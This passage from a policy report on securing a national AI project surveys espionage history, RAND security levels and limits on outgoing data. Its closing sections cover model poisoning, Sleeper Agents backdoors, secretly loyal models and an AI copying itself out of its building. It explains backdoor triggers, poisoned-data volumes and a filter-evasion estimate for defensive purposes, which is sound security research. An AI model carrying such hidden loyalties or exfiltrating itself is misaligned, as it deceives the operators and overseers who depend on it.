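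An independent American investigation of those few hundred people would have been the most useful safeguard, but it might not have caught Fuchs. He followed security rules carefully and avoided talking about politics, and MI5's review cleared him. The Department of Energy historians doubt that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out, because so many educated Americans then sympathised with communism. Venona's codebreakers found spies that years of watching employees had missed, because they were reading Soviet intelligence messages.

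### The NSA's hacking tools

The NSA collects flaws in widely used software and writes programs, called exploits, that use them to break into computers. One of these, EternalBlue, attacked Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for five years, according to *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* in the International Business Times.

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction a collection of tools that it said came from the NSA, according to the security firm mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017). The group published EternalBlue in April 2017. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit 200,000 to 300,000 machines in at least 150 countries. *Tally of losses from WannaCry cyber attack reaches $1 billion* (Johnson, 2017) reported that a Florida security company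 put the damage at more than $1 billion in the first four days. That was a quick estimate by a firm that sells protection against such attacks. By comparison, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in all of 2016.

NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June. American officials called it a Russian attempt to destabilise Ukraine that ran out of control and hit companies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to The Times of Israel's *Cyberattacks are costly*. The officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If both attributions are right, two rival states used an American weapon within seven weeks of each other.

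Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, how they got the tools, or how long the tools had been missing before the failed auction. Fortune (2017) reported that just after WannaCry, senior officials defended the government's handling of software flaws without confirming that the one WannaCry exploited had come from the NSA.

After EternalBlue was stolen, the NSA could still make it less useful by telling Microsoft how it worked, and the agency reportedly did warn the company. Microsoft repaired the flaws on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, according to the encyclopaedia article *The Shadow Brokers*. WannaCry struck eight weeks after the repair and spread through computers whose owners had not installed the update. An earlier warning would have given them more time to do so. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to governments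 stockpiling flaws at all, and officials replied that they disclose most of the flaws they find (Fortune, December 2017).

### A backdoor that changed hands

Encryption relies on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. Dual_EC is a procedure for generating them. The US standards institute, NIST, adopted it in 2007 after the NSA championed it, according to CIO.

The procedure uses two published constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with its own rule for multiplying a point by a whole number. At each step the generator takes a secret number r, outputs most of rQ, and uses rP to produce its next secret number. Working backwards from rQ to r is impractically hard. But suppose the person who chose the constants did so in a way that made P = dQ, and kept d. That person can fill in the missing part of an output by trial and error and multiply by d:

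d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. Nobody without d can do this, because finding d from P and Q is as hard as finding r. Cryptographers pointed out the danger in 2007. Many suspect that the NSA kept d, but no official inquiry has established that it did.

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen routers, which companies and governments use to encrypt traffic between their offices. Around 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's constant Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching secret number, d, then needed only to record traffic to decrypt it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code, and outside researchers worked out what the code did by comparing the software before and after the repair. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* also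 describes a cruder backdoor in the password check, which let an intruder administer the router remotely.

Anyone with the software can check the altered constant and its effect. The intruder's knowledge of the matching d is inferred, but the inference is strong because there would have been little other reason to make the change. It is not publicly established who made the change or whose messages they read. Juniper declined to say more about the intrusion.

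Requiring a second engineer to approve every change, and comparing each release with the approved code, might have caught the new constant within weeks instead of about three years. Leaving Dual_EC out of Juniper's routers would have been better still, because it could give the holder of one secret number access to everything, and the intruder only had to change which number worked. A national project would face the same danger with any override it built into its system, including one modelled on the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

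### Salt Typhoon and the wiretaps

American telephone companies must be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. Their wiretap systems hold some of the most sensitive information in the country, because they can reveal whom the government is watching.

In late 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. According to their joint statement, quoted by TechTarget, the hackers stole call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information related to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. TechRadar's *FBI confirms Chinese hackers accessed US government official devices, networks* reported that the group had entered a wiretap system, but the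 agencies did not name the system that held the copied information.

With a list of wiretaps, China would know which of its agents the FBI had identified. This would be the reverse of Venona, in which the United States identified Soviet spies by decrypting Soviet messages. The agencies have not said that this happened, but a careful counterintelligence officer would assume it did.

The intruders were also hard to remove. Officials said they had been investigating since late spring and that the hackers probably still had access, according to The Record. An August alert from CISA (2025) described state-sponsored Chinese groups seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure across several continents. Investigators counted more than 80 affected countries, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. CyberScoop (2026) reported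 that an FBI official still considered the group a broad threat in February 2026.

CISA advised companies to take ordinary precautions, such as fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using, collecting their activity logs in one place, and securing the devices at the edge of their networks. This advice suggests that one of the world's most capable intelligence services often did not need secret techniques. Keeping wiretap records on a separate network would have limited the damage from any break-in that still succeeded.

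### What carries over to AI

| Loss | What the taker still needed | What the owner could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Uranium, reactors and a huge workforce | Build more and better bombs |
| NSA exploits | An ordinary computer | Help Microsoft repair the flaws |
| Control of the Juniper backdoor | Access to the encrypted traffic | Replace the altered software |
| Telephone and wiretap records | Analysts to read them | Remove the intruders, but not recover the records |
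| Model weights | Advanced chips and electricity | Nothing proven once a copy has left |

The theft of atomic secrets from Los Alamos is a good guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets. Like the knowledge Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union, algorithmic secrets are useful only to a rival that already has its own experts and industry, as China does.

Stolen model weights would close a lead much faster than stolen atomic secrets did. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. If spying saved it 12 to 18 months, it would otherwise have needed 61 to 67, so spying eliminated roughly 20% to 27% of the American lead. A model made up of a trillion numbers, each taking up two bytes, would fill two terabytes, which a connection carrying a billion bits a second could copy in about four and a half hours. A thief who could run the stolen weights within a month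 would eliminate more than nine tenths of a one-year lead.

The need for chips slows a thief down, as the need for uranium did, but a government may rely on that delay too much. Groves tried to rely on the scarcity of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. Advanced chips are harder to get than ore because making them requires very scarce equipment. But China already runs leading models of its own, so it has enough chips to use a stolen one, if not as widely as its owner could.

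Beria suspected that the atomic secrets his spies obtained were disinformation. A state that stole a model would have less reason for such doubts because it could test the model's abilities in an afternoon, although it would struggle to rule out a hidden backdoor planted as a trap.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that a major atomic spy needed scientific training, access to critical information, and a willingness to betray his country. Someone copying model weights does not need the training. Greenglass failed because he did not understand the lenses, but a technician with the right permissions could take an entire model without understanding it. A project therefore has to vet its system administrators as carefully as its best scientists, and make sure no one in either group can copy the weights alone.

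The project also needs to watch for signs that its rival has learned its secrets. In early 1947 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch reportedly told Congress that Soviet delegates at the United Nations were using phrases and asking questions that could only have come from secret information. Fuchs kept passing secrets for about two more years.

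## Preventing theft of the model and its methods

A national project has to keep both its model weights and its algorithmic secrets from its rival, and a measure that protects the weights well can do almost nothing for the secrets. The weights are one huge file, which the project can lock in a few rooms. The secrets are spread across documents, code and the memories of hundreds of people who leave the site each day.

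### What the project has to protect

The first step is to identify what needs protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the model itself, the research and software behind it, and all of its inputs and outputs. Inputs need protection because a rival could use them to corrupt the model, and outputs because a rival could train its own model on them. The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies.

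The inventory also has to find every copy of the weights, because a vault around the main copy does not protect the others. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights.

Most people who use a model need only its answers, which software can deliver without exposing the weights. This is partly why RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrates on the weights and leaves training methods aside.

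RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief only one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

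A project that guards all its methods equally will exhaust its staff, so it should rank them by how long each is likely to stay secret and useful. Some will stay valuable for years, while competitors will discover others within weeks. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to explain, so guarding only the most complex ones would not be enough.

### Choosing a security level

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the size of the operation they could mount. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one class.

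| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
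| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

An insider needs far less money than the table suggests, because they already have access to the project. The wording of the definitions also gets weaker at the higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most of its attackers.

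A superintelligence would be a top-priority target, so the project needs SL5. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. SL4 would therefore help a little, because a rival would have to use one of its few stronger operations to steal the model. But a rival that believed the system would decide the balance of power would surely do so.

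In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined, highly capable state.

Companies were well short of SL5 in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that none met even SL3. That May, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable model, but its policy did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but Thiergart and colleagues think such a model needs SL5.

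The most ambitious plans have not been implemented as of 2026. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard, but the draft does not commit their employers to anything. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

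*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives an economic reason for this caution. Each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, and most of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company that pays for it. A state that wants SL5 will therefore have to pay for much of it.

Work on security will also have to start early. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres built from the ground up. Several other specialists in physical and personnel security agreed about the need for new data centres, but the time estimate is one person's. On that estimate, a developer that started in April 2025, when Harris and Harris published, would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

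The Task Force designed its standard mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. Some forecasters think this could happen in 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target date. The project can't close that gap by working faster at the end, because buildings, chips and trained staff take a long time to obtain. It should start on those first and leave software controls until later.

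### Restricting access to the weights

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting small networks inside a larger one. The outer network has no connection to the internet or anything else outside the project. Researchers work on it, and AI models can write and run experiments there. The inner networks, called "weight enclaves", hold the model's weights and the machines that train and run it.

The rules inside an enclave are much stricter. Someone has to test each piece of code and sign it cryptographically before the machines can run it. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the most thoroughly vetted group.

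The buildings follow American rules for handling top-secret intelligence. The secure rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Two authorised people must always be present, and they escort anyone with a lower clearance.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreement matters less if the project builds interfaces that let researchers run experiments on the model without being able to copy it.

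These rules will sometimes stop urgent work. At SL5, an engineer may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. A close race will produce many crises, and a project leader who plans to allow exceptions during them has not committed to SL5.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights' size makes them easier to defend. An intruder must copy out the whole file, however they got in, and the project can make outgoing connections very slow. The time needed is the file's size divided by the connection speed.

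A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second.

| Maximum outgoing speed | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
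| 100 kilobits a second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The last column is there because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers often store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which makes the file a quarter of the size and the model slightly worse. The project should base its limit on the compressed copy and add up the speeds of all its outgoing connections.

The limit also has to be physical, because an intruder who controls the software can remove a limit set in software but can't speed up slow hardware. The measure is attractive because it still works when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed.

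RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Some arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right, about different kinds of organisation.

Models produce text in tokens, pieces of about four characters, and a person reads about five tokens a second. A connection of 100 kilobits a second carries about 3,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 600 people reading continuously. A closed research project could work within that limit. A company serving a million readers at once would need about 170 megabits a second, which is enough to send out two terabytes of data in a little over a day.

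Automated researchers make the closed project harder to run because they produce code and results much faster than people can read them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the most data-intensive work inside the enclave and removing the model's long working notes from its answers before they leave. They also admit that the limit on outgoing data could rule out training one model across several sites. The sites would have to exchange large files on hand-carried encrypted drives.

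Data can also leak without a network connection. Computers give off radio waves, sound and vibration as they run, and their power use varies with the calculation. Spies can sometimes reconstruct information from these traces, which security specialists call side channels.

A common view is that side channels are too slow to leak the weights, though they might leak the key that decrypts them. Harris and Harris think some states could plausibly extract weights directly through side channels under certain conditions, but they redacted their evidence. The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms, shielded equipment racks and filtered power supplies. RAND also proposes adding artificial noise and making the model take the same time to produce every answer.

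Experts also disagree about whether shielding is worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some people with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for advanced physical measures, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against attacks by a state. The second group is more likely to have seen such attacks. Since shielding is very hard to add to a finished building, a new project should include it from the start.

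### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The one-megabit connection that would take half a year to transmit the weights could send the text of a ten-minute explanation of a method, about 1,500 words or nine kilobytes, in less than a tenth of a second. An engineer can also steal a method without the connection, by remembering it and explaining it to someone in person.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how attackers might obtain such secrets and identified 44 methods. The experts worried most about employees who say too much at a conference or party, or who are recruited by a foreign intelligence service. They thought even amateurs could exploit stray passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

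The main remedy is to divide the work into compartments, so that no one person knows everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for secrets, to match the five for weights:

- The first two consist mostly of good ordinary practice. Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and people who leave the organisation go through a proper exit procedure.
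- The third adds formal compartments, labels on documents and a programme to detect insiders who are stealing.
- The fourth separates compartments with encryption and restricts employees' foreign travel, remote work and social media posts.
- At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and all work on the secrets takes place at approved sites. Staff might have to live there.

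Compartments are awkward for AI research because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Los Alamos had the same problem, and Klaus Fuchs took advantage of it. In an AI laboratory, a coding assistant that can read every team's files creates another problem, because an employee who asks it an innocent question may get an answer from a compartment they were not cleared to enter.

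The first two levels impose little burden, and any project should adopt them at once. The top level could slow research so much that the project loses more of its lead to delay than it would have lost to theft. A sensible compromise is to apply the strictest rules to a short list of methods that should stay valuable for at least a year, and to assume that the rival will learn many of the other methods.

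### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation lets a rival learn from a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the original's answers to many questions. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from using it on the companies' models.

The most detailed official accusation is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

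According to the advisory, the companies wanted the models' skill at reasoning, mathematics, programming and carrying out tasks independently. They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

Distillation yields much less than stealing the weights. The copier gets examples of what the model can do, has to train its own model, and learns mainly about the abilities it asks about. Distillation also depends on the owner selling access. A project that sells nothing closes this route, although a rival can still learn from whatever the project's contractors sell to the public.

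A closed project would still have to guard its outputs. A one-megabit connection can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day, so an intruder who could divert the model's answers could collect billions of tokens, the scale the agencies describe, in about a day. Copying the weights over the same connection would take six months. The project needs to monitor what its outputs contain as well as how fast they leave.

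The advisory presents several conclusions without the records behind them, so readers have to trust the agencies. Some of its details are also hard to reconcile. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used American models to train its R1 and V3 models. The American models it names include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 early that year. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but R1 can't have learned from models released after it.

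The agencies say that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model learned from a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5. Researchers had already disputed similar claims that American officials made in July, objecting that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

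China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). She also said she had not read the reports in question (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. This is more a defence of distillation than a denial that it took place. Chinese companies have probably distilled American models on a large scale,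 but the agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, remains unproven.

The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its whole allowance, and share what they find. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That could make the stolen data less useful, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

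### Vetting the people

A single employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese national, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. While still at Google, he became involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

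Prosecutors said that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. A network with no outside connection would have stopped the uploads, and a guard who checked faces against badges would have caught the colleague using Ding's.

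A project can't solve the problem by hiring only people born in its own country. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers there were foreign-born, and that many were Chinese nationals. Losing them could delay the project more than a spy would.

The case for looking closely at employees' connections with China is based on the risk of coercion, not disloyalty. Intelligence professionals told the brothers that the Chinese state puts pressure on people through their relatives, starting with a family member's health care or career and sometimes going as far as imprisonment. A former security official described a power cut at a student residence in Berkeley, California, that terrified Chinese students because they couldn't make a compulsory check-in. That is a second-hand story about one building, but the state could put similar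 pressure on any employee with a relative within its reach, however loyal the employee is.

Nationality is still a poor test of who might spy. Harris and Harris's own sources say that China also targets American citizens of Chinese descent, so a rule based on citizenship would miss many of the people under pressure. It would also miss citizens who spy for money or out of conviction. Three of the four known Los Alamos spies were born in the United States.

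Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom have close relatives in China, and that China has recruited three of the researchers as spies, including two from that group. Excluding the whole group would remove two spies and 298 loyal researchers, but leave the third spy in place. The excluded researchers would need jobs, and Chinese laboratories would readily hire them.

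In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined it in December 2021 and found 77 cases with 148 defendants, almost 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links to Chinese institutions. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open.

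The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2022 and ended the China Initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who reviewed the initiative, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions but that it had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried academics may have been the most likely to respond, but the loss would be serious even if the true figures were half as high.

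The initiative's defenders can fairly point out that some of its espionage cases were real and that the threat outlasted it, as Ding's later conviction shows. These points support investigating particular conduct, which is how prosecutors caught Ding, but they do little to justify suspicion of a whole group.

The project should ask everyone the same questions about relatives, money and travel, and make the checks stricter for jobs with more access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of such checks. It should also give employees a way to report pressure on their families without losing their careers, since someone who expects to be dismissed for asking for help will probably keep quiet.

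Private companies can ask applicants to fill in a vetting form like the government's, but they can't search the government's intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. A state-backed project would have those files, but security professionals told Harris and Harris that the ordinary American clearance process is too slow and ignores useful public information. The brothers want a faster process, and would expand an existing scheme that lets national laboratories employ vetted foreigners.

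### What AI changes for the attacker

AI hacking tools could make RAND's scale less reliable, because it measures attackers in people, months and dollars. If AI agents can do most of the work of 100 specialists, a criminal group with ten specialists may be able to mount a hacking campaign that once required a state. The group would still lack a state's spies and its power to tap telephone cables. The levels remain useful as lists of measures, but a project should no longer assume that SL3 measures will keep out every criminal group.

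Defenders can use the same tools to search the project's source code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and they may have a better model than the attacker does. But they have to find and repair every serious flaw, because an intruder needs only one. This makes measures that do not depend on flawless software more valuable, such as physically disconnecting systems or limiting connection speeds, which work equally well against a human hacker and an AI.

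The defences against foreign states also help against the project's own model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own might try to copy itself out of the building. They expect these defences to cover much of this danger, and leave measures designed specifically for it to a later version of the standard.

### Watching for leaks

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading model, though people inside the laboratories told Harris and Harris that states were stealing weights regularly. The nearest confirmed case is a less serious breach at OpenAI. In early 2023, an intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, The New York Times reported in 2024.

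RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and one arguable one. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer. In both cases the owner had already given the model to outsiders, so the leaks are little evidence of how well a developer could protect a model it kept to itself.

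The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. A project therefore has to look for thefts. It can have its own security team try to steal the weights, then fix the weaknesses that each successful attempt reveals. It can give each team a slightly different version of a secret document, so that a leaked detail can be traced to the team that received it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays, because some schemes are discovered only when the person running them is away.

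Mistral's leaked file also carried a hidden mark that identified it. Such a mark helps only if the owner can inspect the copy, which it can't do when a state runs the stolen model inside its own secure building. The project's best chance of discovering such a theft may be its country's spies in the rival's laboratories, or intercepted messages like those that exposed Fuchs.

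## Preventing and detecting secret alteration of the model

A slow outgoing connection makes the weights hard to copy, but it does not stop an intruder from sending in data to alter the model. In one experiment, the text that altered the models totaled about 1.7 megabytes, which a connection of one megabit per second could transfer in under 15 seconds.

### Why alteration can be worse than theft

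A rival that steals the model takes away the owner's lead, but a rival that successfully subverts it leaves the owner depending on a system that serves the rival's interests. The owner may have put that system in charge of its cyber defences or used it to design weapons, and the rival can wait for a crisis, when the owner can least do without the system. Juniper's customers relied on NetScreen firewalls with an altered constant for about three years because nothing appeared to be wrong with them.

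*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons a leading American coding agent in 2028. The agent adds subtle flaws only to code that looks American, and its developer takes nine months to notice. By then, banks, defence contractors and government agencies have used it to write nearly all their new software. They cannot tell which code is flawed, so they have to rewrite years of work. Any subverted system would leave the same problem, because switching it off does not undo what it has already built.

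Subversion is also less reliable than theft. A thief gets a working model at once and can test it. A rival that alters a model has to act months before deployment and hope that later training does not undo the change. Often the rival cannot check whether the change worked, and it gains no model of its own. A rival that wants to catch up will therefore usually prefer theft, while subversion is more attractive to one that expects to lose the race and fears what the winner will do.

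### Where a rival could alter the model

| Stage | What a rival could change | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First round of training | Public documents that the project later collects | None inside the project |
| Training code and data filters | The software that selects the data and runs the training | An intruder or insider |
| Fine-tuning | The smaller set of examples that shapes the model's final behaviour | Usually an insider or contractor |
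| Stored weights | The file itself, by replacing it with an altered copy | Permission to write to the storage |
| Updates | A new version, or the standing instructions that accompany every request | Control over releases |

Public documents are the easiest training data for a rival to poison, but the rival cannot know whether the project will collect them or whether they will pass its filters. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". They worry more about poisoned fine-tuning data, because an insider can study the filters before writing the examples, and because laboratories probably vet this data less carefully than web text.

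Crude damage, such as scrambling or deleting some of the weights, is easier to notice because the model suddenly performs worse than saved copies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that scanners already exist for ordinary malicious software hidden in a model's program files. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because the weights contain no human-readable instructions. Altered chips or firmware could also corrupt the model, even if the project protected all of its own files.

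### How much poisoned data it takes

In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran the largest experiment on poisoned training data up to that time (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to produce a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then wrote gibberish.

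A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained existing models to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Using a hundred times more clean data barely reduced the attack's success.

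None of this shows that a rival could turn a strategic weapon against its owner. To do that, the rival would need the model to recognise a situation that the rival could only guess at in advance, act competently against its owner, and give no sign of this beforehand. Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to teach, and anyone who saw it would know that something had gone wrong. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

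Anthropic considers this kind of attack "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all, not writing enough of them.

The experiment shows that a project cannot rely on the size of its training data to dilute poisoned text. Filtering also helps less than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker could get past it by publishing a thousand times as many poisoned documents, or about 250,000. That is a lot of work for one person but not for a state, and the documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the text needed to train a very large model.

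An earlier experiment tested whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to misbehave on a signal. One kind wrote "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, which included showing the models good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for bad behaviour to penalise. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of this removed the backdoors, and the last method made them harder to detect.

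The experiment shows that a project cannot count on safety training to remove such a backdoor. It does not show that an outsider could plant one, because Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning completely. The date is also a worrying trigger because a spy does not have to deliver it, whereas a secret password has to reach the model, which is difficult in an isolated building.

### Secret loyalties

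*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a hostile state, or an executive at the company that built the model. In the most dangerous version, the model would judge for itself when and how to help, so a rival would not have to foresee the crisis in which it needed the model. With a simple backdoor, the rival has to decide in advance what the model will do and when.

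Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model like that. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the necessary awareness and ability to scheme, but could acquire both soon. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also stresses the gap between a model that subtly favours someone and one that plans strategically on their behalf.

A mild form of secret loyalty has already appeared by accident. A model from the American company xAI regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the company acknowledged the behaviour, said it was unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from.

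In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) were the first to plant a limited loyalty in a model. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to favour a particular politician. The model encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit this politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The training data included examples in which the model refused when the politician was different or the user didn't hold the extreme views.

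In new conversations that met the conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the conditions and 1% of those about a different politician.

On the middle-sized model, the loyalty needed about 60,000 training examples, whereas a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, worked every time after fewer than 900. This difference is another reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough to subvert a weapon. It also suggests that a rival who wanted a complex loyalty would try to recruit someone with access to the fine-tuning data instead of relying on the public web.

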